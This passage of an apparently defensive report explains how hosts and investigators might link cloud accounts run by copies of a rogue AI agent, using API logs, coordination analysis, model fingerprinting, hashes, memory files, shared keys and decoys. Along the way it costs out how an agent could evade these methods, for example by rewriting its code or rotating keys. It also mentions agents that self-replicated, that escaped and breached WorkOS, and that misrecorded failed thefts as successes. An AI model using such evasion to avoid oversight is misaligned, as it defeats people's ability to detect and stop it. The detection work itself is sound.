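Agents that run their own models, as Palisade's Qwen replicas did, send the providers no traffic. One interviewee put the minimum for a frontier-capable system at eight to sixteen GPUs. At October's rate, an eight-GPU server costs $526 a day, which a well-funded agent could afford. Running a less capable model may even cost less than using a commercial provider. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could generate five million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, which would cost about $75 from a commercial provider. Renting the single A100 that ran Palisade's smaller models costs $24 to $48 a day. An agent that can manage with such a model can therefore stay out of the providers' records without spending more, though it will be less capable.

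## Comparing what the accounts do

An agent that runs its own model sends nothing to a model provider, but it still has to send instructions to its cloud host. Each time a customer starts a machine, adds a disk or opens a port, the customer's software sends the host a request known as an API call. Hosts normally log each call with the time, the credential used, the settings requested and whether the call succeeded. Investigators can compare these logs even when two accounts share no payment card, document or address.

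### Turning logs into something comparable

A log shows the order of an account's calls and several other habits, including its choice of scaling limits, which set how many machines the host may start automatically as demand changes.

| Habit | What a match could mean | Why unrelated accounts might match | What varying it costs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of API calls | One script or one way of working | Both customers followed the host's tutorial | Testing the new order, and failures when a step depends on an earlier one |
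| Region | One preference | It is the default or the cheapest | Higher prices or a longer wait for machines |
| Machine type | The accounts run the same model | Popular models need the same hardware | Slower or more expensive hardware |
| Resource names | One naming rule | Public tools supply default names | Almost nothing, if copies can still find their machines |
| Scaling limits | One template | Defaults and round numbers | Little |
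| Working hours | One schedule | Same time zone, or jobs that run at midnight | Idle time |
| Reaction to a suspension | One fallback plan | Honest customers also leave or open new accounts | Slower recovery |

A simple way to compare the order of calls is to split each log into overlapping runs of three. Take two accounts that each made seven calls:

- Account A: check quota, list images, add key, start machine, attach disk, open port, label machine.
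- Account B: check quota, list images, add key, start machine, attach disk, label machine, open port.

Each account has five runs of three calls. The first three runs are the same in both accounts, but the last two differ because the final two calls are swapped. Together the accounts have seven different runs and share three of them, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or 43%.

To interpret the 43%, the host needs to know how often other pairs of accounts score that high. Suppose 80% of pairs with one controller reach 43%, but so do 25% of unrelated pairs that rent similar machines. The likelihood ratio is only 3.2. The host could leave out any run that appears in its own tutorials, since honest beginners copy those. If 40% of pairs with one controller and 1% of unrelated pairs still reach 43%, the ratio rises to 40. The stricter comparison misses more of the agent's accounts but gives much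 better evidence about those it finds.

A suspension can also reveal links, because other copies of the agent may react to it, for example by replacing their login keys. Suppose one honest account in 1,000 replaces its keys in any ten-minute period. After suspending one suspicious account, a host with 100,000 customers would see about 100 others replace their keys within ten minutes by chance. If it suspended another suspicious account a week later, it should expect only 0.1 honest accounts to replace their keys both times. That assumes the coincidences are independent, which isn't true of customers whose software replaces keys every few minutes. The agent also learns from each suspension, so this test is best for accounts that the host would have suspended anyway.

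### Amazon's mining case

In November 2025, engineers on GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, linked intrusions in several customers' cloud accounts, mainly by noticing similar techniques in each. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* reports that the campaign began on 2 November and used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency at the customers' expense.

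The intruder first checked how many machines the account could run and tested the stolen credential's permissions without starting anything. Mining software was running within ten minutes of the break-in. The intruder created container clusters, more than 50 in some attacks, and 14 groups of ordinary rented machines. Each machine group was set to run 20 machines and could grow to 999, so the 14 groups could have reached almost 14,000 machines if the customer's quota had allowed it. The intruder then used up the remaining quota with individual machines and turned on a setting that prevents deletion until someone switches it off.

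Some of the recurring details are much better evidence than others. All the requests came from Amazon's standard toolkit for Python, which is too common to link the accounts. The machine groups' names all combined the payment type, the region and a group number. Few unrelated operators would choose that naming pattern along with the same limits and order of steps.

But one script could produce all these details, and a second criminal with a copy of it would reproduce them. AWS attributes the campaign to a single threat actor without explaining how it ruled out a second. The containers also used one software image, which had over 100,000 downloads, but that figure doesn't show how many accounts the intruder entered. A single attack with 50 clusters running ten containers each could produce 500 downloads.

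GuardDuty could spot logins from an unfamiliar network and unusual API calls because the victims were real customers with a history. A new account that an agent opened itself has no history of legitimate use, so the host can only compare it with other customers.

### Accounts that act at the same time

An agent could write a different script for each account, but the accounts might still act together. Facebook used this kind of coordination to find fake and hijacked accounts. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe the system, SynchroTrap, which works in three steps:

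1. It counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a page or an IP address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
2. It divides the number of matched actions by the total number of different actions over a period such as a week. This is the same Jaccard measure as in the example above.
3. It connects every pair of accounts above a chosen threshold and treats all accounts that are connected, directly or through others, as one group.

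In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security specialists inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious in each of the five monitored activities. Facebook's existing detection systems for three of those activities had missed 76% to 98% of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

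The 99% figure measures whether the accounts were malicious, not whether each group had one controller. Two sellers of fake followers who promoted the same page in the same week could end up in one group. The third step also makes false merges more likely, because one account that resembles members of two groups joins them. One wrong address can join two clusters of Bitcoin wallets in much the same way.

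SynchroTrap may also be less suited to small populations. Facebook discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts because almost all accounts in larger groups turned out to be malicious, so it would have ignored an agent with 50 accounts. A cloud host could lower the cutoff, but it would find more groups of honest customers who happened to act at the same time. Many customers start machines when GPU prices fall or move their work during an outage. Simultaneous actions are more useful evidence when they recur and involve something rare, such as an obscure software image.

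An agent could avoid detection by spreading out its actions over time, but Cao and colleagues prove that only a limited number of accounts can act on one object undetected. If the observation period contains w time windows, that number is below the number of ways to choose half of the windows. With ten windows, the limit is 252 accounts. In their example of a week divided into hours, w is 168 and the limit is about 10⁴⁹, which is too high to matter in practice. They argue more persuasively that waiting costs attackers money, because attackers rent machines for a limited time and have deadlines to meet. An agent with no deadline has less reason to hurry, although it still pays rent while it waits.

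### When a language model chooses the actions

Amazon's intruder repeated the same steps because a script carried them out. A language model can choose different steps in each account, so its actions may not follow a recognizable pattern. One specialist whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed warned that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each deployment, leaving no common signature to look for.

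Three other interviewees who assessed which kinds of behaviour might reveal an autonomous AI all doubted that timing would. Attackers already randomise their timing, and a rogue AI could keep human working hours. It might not need to disguise its timing at all, because an agent in no hurry could work at an ordinary pace.

The three considered output patterns the most reliable sign. An AI might do far more than a task needs, for example by disguising an entire codebase when a human attacker would disguise one function. It might also use the skills of a state hacking team against a trivial target.

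The interviewees were asking how to distinguish an autonomous AI from a person using AI, which is a different problem from linking accounts. If most autonomous agents are too thorough, thoroughness can't show that two of them belong to the same population. A more specific shared excess might, such as two accounts both making four unnecessary backups of the same kind of file. The interviewees also had no confirmed rogue agent to check their opinions against.

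An experiment in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows how easily behaviour can mislead, even when the task is only to detect agents. It tested 24 programs on a Windows laptop: 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine ordinary programs. Three of the ordinary programs were "behavioural twins" that ran the same scripts as agents but contacted a service with no AI, such as a catalogue of software packages.

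The researchers tried two behavioural rules. Both looked for a program that kept an encrypted connection open while running a command shell, but one considered only certain types of program. Both rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Leaving aside the AI components, 9 of the 13 programs flagged by the narrower rule were agents (69%), compared with 10 of 14 for the broader rule (71%).

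The sample is too small to generalize from these percentages, and the 95% confidence interval for the 69% figure runs from 39% to 91%. Canale and Soulis also built the twins to be as difficult as possible for such rules, and they didn't test more detailed patterns of timing and data volume. But their argument doesn't depend on the sample, because a test that looks only at behaviour must give the same answer for two programs that behave identically. Comparing behaviour will therefore link two unrelated companies that run the same automation. The researchers could separate agents from twins only by identifying the service at the other end of the connection.

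### Telling models apart by their actions

Researchers have had more success identifying which model an agent runs on. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 models the same scaffold and had them look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, keypresses and the pauses between them. The researchers then trained a program to recognise each model from these records.

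They measured success with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 100%. The most recognisable model scored 96% on one set of tasks, and the least recognisable scored 45% on another. Guessing would score about 7%. The average score was 27% after ten recorded events, 72% after a hundred and 75% for complete sessions. An account that makes only a few API calls may therefore reveal little about its model.

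The pauses between actions were the most useful clue. The interviewees had doubts about timing, but they were mostly discussing when an agent works and whether its rhythm looks human. The pauses in the experiment lasted seconds and partly reflect how quickly a model responds, so they may change if the agent moves to a different GPU. The researchers didn't test this.

Random delays made the models much harder to recognise, but the program largely recovered once the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. The same happened when they told the models to follow a fixed procedure. On one set of shopping tasks, the program's score fell from 92% to 44%, then rose to 96% after retraining. The researchers could retrain it because they knew which model had produced each session. To do the same, investigators of a rogue agent would need accounts they had already linked to it by other means.

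Investigators would also need to know which scaffold the agent uses. A program trained on one scaffold did little better than chance on another, though training on both gave scores of 74% to 81%. The habits that Lugoloobi and colleagues measured therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold. If investigators already know that two accounts run the same scaffold, a match in habits may add little evidence of a link.

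Other methods require giving the agent tasks. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) presents coding agents with pairs of similar situations and records which actions they choose, in what order, and how they respond to feedback from their tools. *AgentTrace* (2026) sends an agent test inputs and infers its model from the instructions it passes to its tools and the resulting errors. A host that has only an account's log can't set these tasks. *AgentTrace* also selects from a known list of models, which might not include one that the agent had retrained.

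None of these experiments tested API calls at a cloud host. They make it plausible that such calls would reveal the model too, but a host would have to measure the error rates on its own customers.

### What GPU activity can show

A host that can't see inside a rented machine may be able to measure its power use, GPU load and network traffic, which can suggest what kind of work the machine is doing. Training a large model usually keeps many GPUs busy for days, with regular bursts of traffic between them. Answering queries (inference) tends to produce a load that rises and falls with demand and needs much less traffic between machines. Cryptocurrency mining often runs at a steady load and exchanges little data.

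This kind of classification could rule out some accounts, since a machine that only mines cryptocurrency isn't running a copy of the agent. It's much weaker at linking the rest, because a chatbot company and a rogue agent that run the same model will put similar loads on their GPUs. If 95% of the agent's machines and 40% of other GPU customers' machines show signs of inference, finding those signs has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

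Memory use is weak evidence of a model's size, because common inference software reserves most of a GPU's memory when it starts, however large the model is. Compression also changes how much space a model takes up, and can shrink a 54 GB model to about 14 GB. Even an accurate estimate of size would not distinguish the rogue agents' accounts from those of other customers running models that large.

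The cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues considered spikes in GPU use one of the most visible signs of an agent that hosts its own model. That may be true inside an organisation that didn't expect its GPUs to be busy, but heavy use is normal at a company that rents GPUs to thousands of customers.

### Habits of the model and habits of the lineage

Investigators should compare the suspected accounts with unrelated accounts that run the same model in the same scaffold, not with all the host's customers, because honest customers' accounts may behave similarly if they run the same model.

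The likelihood ratio can depend heavily on the comparison group. Suppose 90% of the agent's accounts name their machines in a certain way, compared with 5% of all customers. The ratio against all customers is 18. But if 60% of unrelated accounts with the same model and scaffold use the same names, the ratio against that group is only 1.5. An investigator who used only the first ratio could mistake unrelated accounts running a popular model for part of the rogue population.

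A host may not know which of its customers use the same model, so the investigator can run the model many times in the same scaffold, on a similar task but without the agent's memory, and record what it does. Habits that recur across these runs probably come from the model or scaffold, while those that appear only in the suspicious accounts are more likely to come from the agent's instructions or past experience.

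Habits that come from past events are the most promising for identifying a lineage. One account might number its machines up to 17 and another, opened the next day, might start at 18. Several accounts might avoid a region where the host suspended an earlier copy, or keep requesting a machine type that the host withdrew months ago. A fresh copy of the model would have no reason to do these things. But such habits can also come from a public template, so investigators should check whether other customers have them.

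Different behaviour is weak evidence that accounts are unrelated. Palisade's replicas varied their methods although they had the same prompt, and a copy that switches to another model may lose its old habits while keeping the same goals and funds. An investigator who linked only accounts that behave alike would mistake such a population for several separate ones.

### The cost of behaving differently

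An agent can change its habits without buying anything, but doing so makes it slower and less reliable. A random delay of up to five seconds before each action adds an average of 42 minutes to 1,000 actions, which uses about $15 of rent at October's rate for eight H100s. Pretending to keep office hours can cost far more. If the agent uses the server for only eight hours a day, it wastes $351 of the $526 daily rent. It could avoid most of that loss by limiting API calls to office hours and running the model overnight, but the GPU load would then continue around the clock.

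Unfamiliar steps are also more likely to fail. Suppose setting up a copy takes 50 steps. If each step works 99.9% of the time when the agent follows a tested routine, the whole setup succeeds 95% of the time. If the agent improvises to avoid repeating itself and each step works 99% of the time, the setup succeeds only 61% of the time. Hops in Palisade's chain took an average of 54 minutes. If each attempt took that long and every failure wasted a full attempt, a working copy would take an average of about 89 minutes with improvisation, compared with 57 with the tested routine. These success rates are illustrative, and a more capable model might lose much less by improvising.

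Habits the agent learned from experience are more expensive to give up because they are useful. Suppose accounts last ten days in three regions but only one day in a fourth, and the agent has learned to avoid the fourth. If replacing an account costs $100, each account in the first three regions costs the agent $10 a day. Keeping a quarter of its accounts in the fourth region to hide the preference would raise the average cost per account to $32.50 a day.

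## Comparing scaffold code, prompts and memory files

An agent that avoids a region because a host once suspended it there has to record that lesson, usually in its memory files. Investigators with access to those files can read the lesson directly instead of inferring it from API calls. They can also compare the scaffold's code, the prompt that sets the agent's goals and any keys the agent keeps across accounts. Code is the easiest of these to compare, but it's often weak evidence of a common controller because people routinely publish and copy it.

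### When investigators can read the files

A host can usually read whatever a customer stores unencrypted on its disks, including saved images of whole machines, but not a disk the customer has encrypted with a key the host doesn't hold. Some processors also encrypt a running machine's memory, so the host can't read that either.

A host's contract with a customer may limit when staff can read the customer's files. In the US, the Stored Communications Act generally allows a provider to examine files on its own service but restricts it from disclosing their contents. The Act makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten life and for protecting the provider's own rights or property, and police normally need a warrant. Two hosts with one suspicious account each may therefore be unable to swap files. They may find it easier to exchange hashes, which reveal little to anyone who doesn't already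 have a copy of the file.

Investigators can read code in a public repository without a host's help. They can also examine machines that police have seized or that a victim hands over.

Much of what the public knows about agents' files comes from mistakes. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that Unit 42 uncovered the operation because the hacker's AI agent misconfigured a file server, exposing its session logs and settings. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike traced an attack on South Korean banks partly through open directories containing prompts and session histories. The directories had been open for about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings.

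Other exposures end sooner. The Recon server, where Google found thousands of stolen secrets, also exposed a memory directory and files of agent instructions. Help Net Security reports that the open directory became a working dashboard shortly after it was detected. Investigators who find such a directory and have the authority to copy it should do so immediately. These cases come from careless operators, so a more careful agent might never expose its files this way.

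### Exact and fuzzy hashes

The quickest way to compare two files is by exact hash, which Bianco ranked as the easiest kind of indicator to replace. A host can use a hash to look for a file among millions without comparing full contents.

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code for a file. Changing a single character of the file flips about half of those bits, so the new code is no more similar to the old one than an unrelated file's code would be.

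A fuzzy hash gives similar codes to similar files. The program ssdeep does this by cutting a file into pieces and reducing each piece to one character. The table shows a simplified version of this method on a six-line settings file. Each line is one piece, and its length determines its letter, so a 12-character line becomes L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet.

| Original line | Letter | Edited line | Letter |
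|---|---|---|---|
| name: worker | L | name: worker | L |
| region: us-east | O | region: us-east | O |
| save notes daily | P | save notes daily | P |
| report at noon | N | report at midnight | R |
| retry 3 times | M | retry 3 times | M |
| log errors | J | log errors | J |

The fuzzy code changes from LOPNMJ to LOPRMJ, so five of the six letters still match. Characters in the two files' exact hashes would match only by chance.

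Real ssdeep uses a better calculation for each piece and chooses where to cut based on the text, so inserting a paragraph changes only the part of the code that covers nearby pieces. A 5 KB text file gets a code of about 50 characters, and editing one line usually changes one or two of them. The program scores the similarity of two codes from 0 to 100.

Another fuzzy hash, TLSH, counts how often short combinations of characters occur throughout the file and summarises the counts. Comparing two TLSH hashes gives a distance, so a low number means the files are similar. TLSH works better than ssdeep when small edits are scattered through a file, because ssdeep needs a run of unchanged pieces to recognise a match. Neither works well on very short files.

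A high similarity score can still be weak evidence, because two strangers who download the same public scaffold and change a few settings will have almost identical files. Investigators should therefore remove everything that appears in the public version and compare what is left.

### Layers, structure and coding style

Many cloud programs run in containers, and a container image is a stack of layers, each with an exact hash. The bottom layer may be a standard operating system that thousands of customers use, while the top layer may hold one customer's own code. Image stores already keep these hashes, so a host can list the accounts that hold a particular layer without opening it.

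A matching layer is strong evidence only if the layer is private. The mining software that Amazon found in its customers' accounts came in an image with over 100,000 downloads, so two accounts could easily share it by chance. Rebuilding a layer from the same instructions tends to produce a new hash, because the files get new timestamps. A match suggests that two accounts have copies of one build, but a mismatch doesn't show that their code differs.

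If an agent has renamed things or rearranged the text of its code, investigators can still compare the program's structure, including which functions call which others and how the steps fit together. Two versions of a program can match this way despite new names and comments, but not after a redesign. Unrelated programs that do the same job can also match. Almost every scaffold sends a prompt to a model, reads the reply, runs a tool and saves the result, so a match on that loop is very weak evidence that two programs are related.

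Coding style has helped investigators recognise human programmers by their habits in naming things, writing comments and laying out code. It's much less useful when a model writes the code. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* (2026) reconstructs the work of bandcampro, a Russian-speaking criminal who ran a small network of hacked computers through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent. Gemini wrote all of the code and 89% of the text in the logs. The code's style would point to Gemini, which many unrelated people use. Investigators would learn more about bandcampro from his own messages, which made up the other 11%, but a rogue agent's logs might contain no messages from a person.

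The quality of the code is no longer a good guide to who is behind an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that an operation's sophistication has stopped being a reliable sign of this, because AI gives lone operators skills that once required a team.

### Why code matches don't last

A model that can write a scaffold can also rewrite it. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use. People designed that process, but a rogue agent could do the same with its own scaffold.

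Rewriting the scaffold code would cost little. Bollinger and colleagues estimate $75 for five million tokens, or $15 per million. At four characters per token, a large scaffold with 500 KB of code is about 125,000 tokens, so writing it out once would cost about $1.90. Ten attempts would cost $19, less than 4% of a day's rent for a server with eight H100s. The agent would also lose time testing the new code, and a fault might stop some copies from working.

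Suppose an agent uses a private scaffold but rewrites it for 80% of its accounts, and only one unrelated pair of accounts in 1,000 has similar code. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.001, or 200. A mismatch has a ratio of 0.8/0.999, or about 0.8, so it barely counts against a common controller. A match is also more likely between two accounts from the same week than between accounts from different months, since the agent has had less time to rewrite its code. To prepare, hosts can keep dated hashes of files from accounts they suspend.

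TrendAI recommends that defenders look for persistent behaviour instead, such as hacked machines contacting a server at regular intervals. That helps detect one kind of malware, but other criminals' machines also contact their servers regularly, so this behaviour may not show which accounts share a controller.

### ARTEX and the danger of false merges

ARTEX, the open-source hacking framework, shows how misleading a code match can be. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a developer called Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026 for authorised security tests. A user gives it a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. The developer closed the project in October, after CrowdStrike linked it to the attack on South Korean banks. By then it had more than 12,000 forks, which are separate copies that other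 people can modify.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the bureau attributed its use to various malicious actors. The table lists some known users, including cases from *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (iAfrica, 2026) and *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

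| User | Use of ARTEX |
|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | Tried to enter more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 environments |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine |
| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, North Korean groups | Automated parts of their attacks |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Exposed the data of about 67,000 people at South Korean banks |
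| A South Korean gang | Attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX |
| A security researcher | Ran tests in which an agent escaped and breached the software firm WorkOS |
| WorkOS | Tested its own systems after the breach |

An investigator who treated ARTEX as a link would put spies from two countries, a criminal gang and WorkOS into one population. That population would include the agent that had attacked WorkOS.

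Counting ARTEX installations doesn't show how many controllers there are. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Censys, a firm that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines exposing an ARTEX console in early November. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving roughly 815 deployments that looked distinct.

The identical machines might belong to two controllers, one for each block, or to hundreds of customers of a hosting firm that installs ARTEX for them. The other 815 could have fewer than 815 controllers, because one person can set up several machines differently. Investigators would need payment records, logins or the contents of the machines to work out how many controllers there are.

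The counts also don't measure how many installations are malicious. Check Point, another security firm, found 1,608 live consoles, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) cautions that such figures don't establish how many are controlled by criminals. Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 machines it found also ran another tool it classes as a threat, but that class includes ScopeSentry, a scanner from ARTEX's developer that can have legitimate uses.

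A match on the exact version of ARTEX helps link accounts only if that version is rare. The security firm Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants. If 130 variants were equally common, and one controller always used the same variant, a match would have a likelihood ratio of 130 among ARTEX users. But if half of all users ran the most popular variant, a match on it would have a ratio of 2. A variant used by only one installation in 500 would have a ratio of 500, unless its author had just released it to a small group of buyers.

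New versions keep appearing, and it isn't always clear who owns them. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes AntiFox as a fork of ARTEX 0.1.1. AntiFox is also open source, so many people can use it too. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling a Pro version. Microsoft hasn't linked ThreatBook to the attacks. Two accounts running a paid version may be used by separate customers of the same seller.

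Two sets of code found on the same network may still have different controllers. In Microsoft's *One intrusion, two cyberattackers* (2026), investigators responding to one group's attack found signs of a second, unrelated attacker in the same environment. A poorly protected machine may attract several intruders, so investigators should treat files from a hacked server more cautiously than files from a machine the agent rented.

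Relying on code can also make one operation look like several. Anthropic found several criminal groups that it suspected were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment. The groups used different tools and methods, but Anthropic judged from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. That is a looser connection than a common controller, since many criminals have similar aims. Money moving between the groups, or messages coordinating their work, would be stronger evidence.

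The best way to distinguish ARTEX users is to look at what each one has added. Check Point found ten installations that exposed their full databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' steps. DeepSeek Flash models appeared most often, so the choice of model would do little to distinguish the installations. One database contained 292 objectives, 230 findings and 400,791 agent messages from a cryptocurrency campaign. If part of that record appeared in a second account, shared use of the public ARTEX code couldn't explain the match.

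### What the files keep alive

An agent can replace its code and carry on, but it still needs its instructions, plans and credentials. The bandcampro case shows how little text it takes to preserve them. The criminal had three files, which came to about 5 KB and fit on four printed pages:

- The first told Gemini that it was an authorised security tester and that it should save any credentials it found.
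- The second described the network of hacked computers and how to run it.
- The third gave six steps for restoring the operation on a new server.

On 23 March 2026 he told a new session to study the migration. Within six minutes, Gemini had read the guide, set up a working control server on another machine, and fixed the errors that came up.

The whole recovery took longer than six minutes. When the criminal came back from a break an hour and a half later, none of the hacked computers had connected to the new server. Gemini eventually found that the old server was still receiving some of their traffic and told him to turn it off. All eight computers were back online 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first instruction, and a larger network might have taken longer.

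Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) explains that Gemini reloaded the first file at the start of every session. Each session therefore started with the same instructions, as copies of a rogue agent might. The server software kept everything in memory and wrote nothing to disk. An investigator who examined only the server's disk after a shutdown would have found little, but the three text files could have revealed how the operation worked.

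If investigators found the same scaffold code, prompt and memory file in two accounts, each would be evidence of something different. Criminals share prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so the prompt might come from a forum. TrendAI warns that they could share scaffold code and memory files just as easily. The most useful evidence in these files would be private details that a stranger couldn't use, such as a password to a server that both accounts still log in to.

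Operation Snowball left a much larger record. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Malbear Labs, a nonprofit that studies malware, found an attacker's open directory containing more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports. Over more than two weeks, the agent had attacked a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud. When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement, so its code might have differed between the first week and the second.

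The agent's prompt was about 78,000 characters long. Two accounts wouldn't have the same prompt of that length by chance, but they could both have copied it from a third party. Matching progress would be harder to explain that way. The prompt made the attack into a game, and Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that the agent had 3,725 points when Malbear found it. A second account that had the same prompt and started at 3,725 points would probably have inherited the first agent's memory, while starting at zero would suggest only a common source for the prompt.

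### Reconstructing descent from memory files

Inherited memory could also show the order in which copies separated. Suppose three accounts' memory files begin with the same 100 entries, and two of them share another 30. All three probably descend from one agent, and those two probably separated from each other after the third had split off. Shared mistakes would be particularly useful evidence of common descent. If a host allows 400 machines, two unrelated agents might both record that limit correctly, but they are less likely to both write 40 by accident. Scholars use shared copying errors in the same way to work out which manuscripts descend from a common original.

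No public case has tested this comparison on a rogue agent. It could wrongly link two unrelated agents that picked up the same mistake from one web page, or miss a copy that summarised its memory and deleted the entries linking it to the others.

Investigators can check whether copies still work together by looking for complementary plans. If one account's task list covers the first half of a job and another's covers the second half, that suggests coordination even though the lists have nothing in common. The evidence is stronger if each account later uses the other's results.

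### When an agent's records are wrong

An agent's notes can be wrong. Check Point found that agents in the cryptocurrency campaign sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. The agents made serious discoveries, but the campaign earned the attacker nothing. Malbear doesn't say in its post on Operation Snowball whether its researchers checked the agent's claims with any victim. Amazon captured agent records with decoy systems but couldn't verify all the results claimed in them.

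The same problem would arise if a rogue agent recorded that it had installed copies on 20 servers. Some of the installations might have failed, and some of the servers might belong to companies whose systems it never entered. An investigator who added all 20 to the population would risk false merges. Each server needs independent confirmation, such as a login or a file transfer in the host's own records.

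Credentials are easy to misread too, because an agent may have stolen them. CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise* describes an exposed server that held agent transcripts alongside stolen private keys for cryptocurrency wallets. Two accounts with the same wallet key may both have got it from one list of stolen keys. The shared key is much stronger evidence of a link if both accounts pay their rent from that wallet and fund it with their earnings.

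Transcripts can help determine whether a person is in charge. Operation Snowball's operator set targets, told the agent to leave three machines alone and sent short messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, concluded that the agent wasn't rogue, because it was doing what its operator had programmed it to do. But a lack of human messages wouldn't prove that an agent was rogue. The agents in the cryptocurrency campaign sent each other hundreds of thousands of messages without another prompt from the person who had set their goals. Investigators would need to find out who gave the first instruction and whether that person could still stop the agents.

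### Keys that copies use to recognise one another

Copies that share money or plans need a way to tell each other apart from investigators and thieves. They could use a cryptographic key pair. One copy sends a random number, and the other signs it with a private key. The first copy checks the signature with the matching public key. No public case shows a rogue agent population doing this, so what follows is inferred from how such keys work.

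If every copy of the agent used the same private key, finding that key in two accounts would be very strong evidence of a link, because honest customers would have no reason to hold it and anyone who wanted to frame them would have to steal it. As with SSH keys, a matching public key would be weaker evidence, but a signature on a new random number would show that the account had access to the private key at that moment.

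The closest known case is ordinary malware called PoeLLM, described in Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026). Infected machines find their control server by reading a poem on GitHub. Each machine picks out four words and converts them into a network address using a dictionary built into the malware. The operator changed the address 11 times in about six months but never changed the dictionary. Moving the server only required a new version of the poem, while changing the dictionary would have meant updating every infected machine. A shared secret key might go unchanged for the same reason, although the dictionary itself isn't secret, since anyone with a sample of the malware can read it.

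An agent can easily create a new key, but it risks losing contact with copies that don't receive it in time. Suppose an agent has 50 copies, and each has a 95% chance of receiving the new key before the old one stops working. On average, 2.5 copies would lose contact, and the chance of losing none is only 8%. Replacing the lost copies would cost about $250 at $100 an account, and the agent would lose whatever they had learned since their last backup. The agent could avoid most of these losses by accepting both keys for longer, but the old key would then continue to link its accounts.

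The agent has a harder problem if investigators have the private key. They could sign a false message announcing a new key, so the copies could no longer trust any announcement signed with the old one. If the agent had another secure way into each machine, it could install the new key directly at little cost. Otherwise it might have to rebuild all 50 copies. New accounts would cost $5,000, and renting 50 servers for an hour before they were working would add about $1,100 at October's H100 rate.

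That is less than a quarter of the $26,300 that the 50 servers cost each day, so a well-funded agent could afford it. Speed may be a bigger difficulty, because opening 50 accounts at once could attract attention, while opening them gradually would leave some copies using a key that investigators could use to forge messages.

An agent could instead give each copy its own key, so that no private key appeared in two accounts. But every copy would then need a way to recognise the other 49. If each copy kept a list of the others' public keys, an investigator who found one list could use it to look for the rest.

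## Using decoy servers and planted text

A reused key or a copied memory file links two accounts only if the agent leaves it where an investigator can find it. Investigators can also create indicators themselves. They can set up a decoy server that looks like a usable target and records whoever contacts it. They can also plant a canary, which is distinctive content that an agent will read and a model provider can later find in its logs.

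### Decoys that pose as AI services

A language model usually keeps nothing between requests, so the scaffold must send it the agent's instructions and relevant memory each time. A decoy server that poses as a model therefore receives text that a host might never see.

Amazon captured agents' memory this way with MadPot, a decoy network that it says has tens of thousands of sensors. Some of the sensors imitated popular services for querying language models. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, agents running ARTEX sent these decoys requests containing operating memory from their campaigns. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) dates Amazon's announcement to 13 November, the same day as the FBI's alert.

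In the most prominent campaign, the agents searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted their model keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. They used the pooled keys to pay for the queries they needed to find more. Cybernews reports that the operators told the agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries, favour companies' live sites over personal projects, and grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. The deepfake attacks on cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks were a separate campaign.

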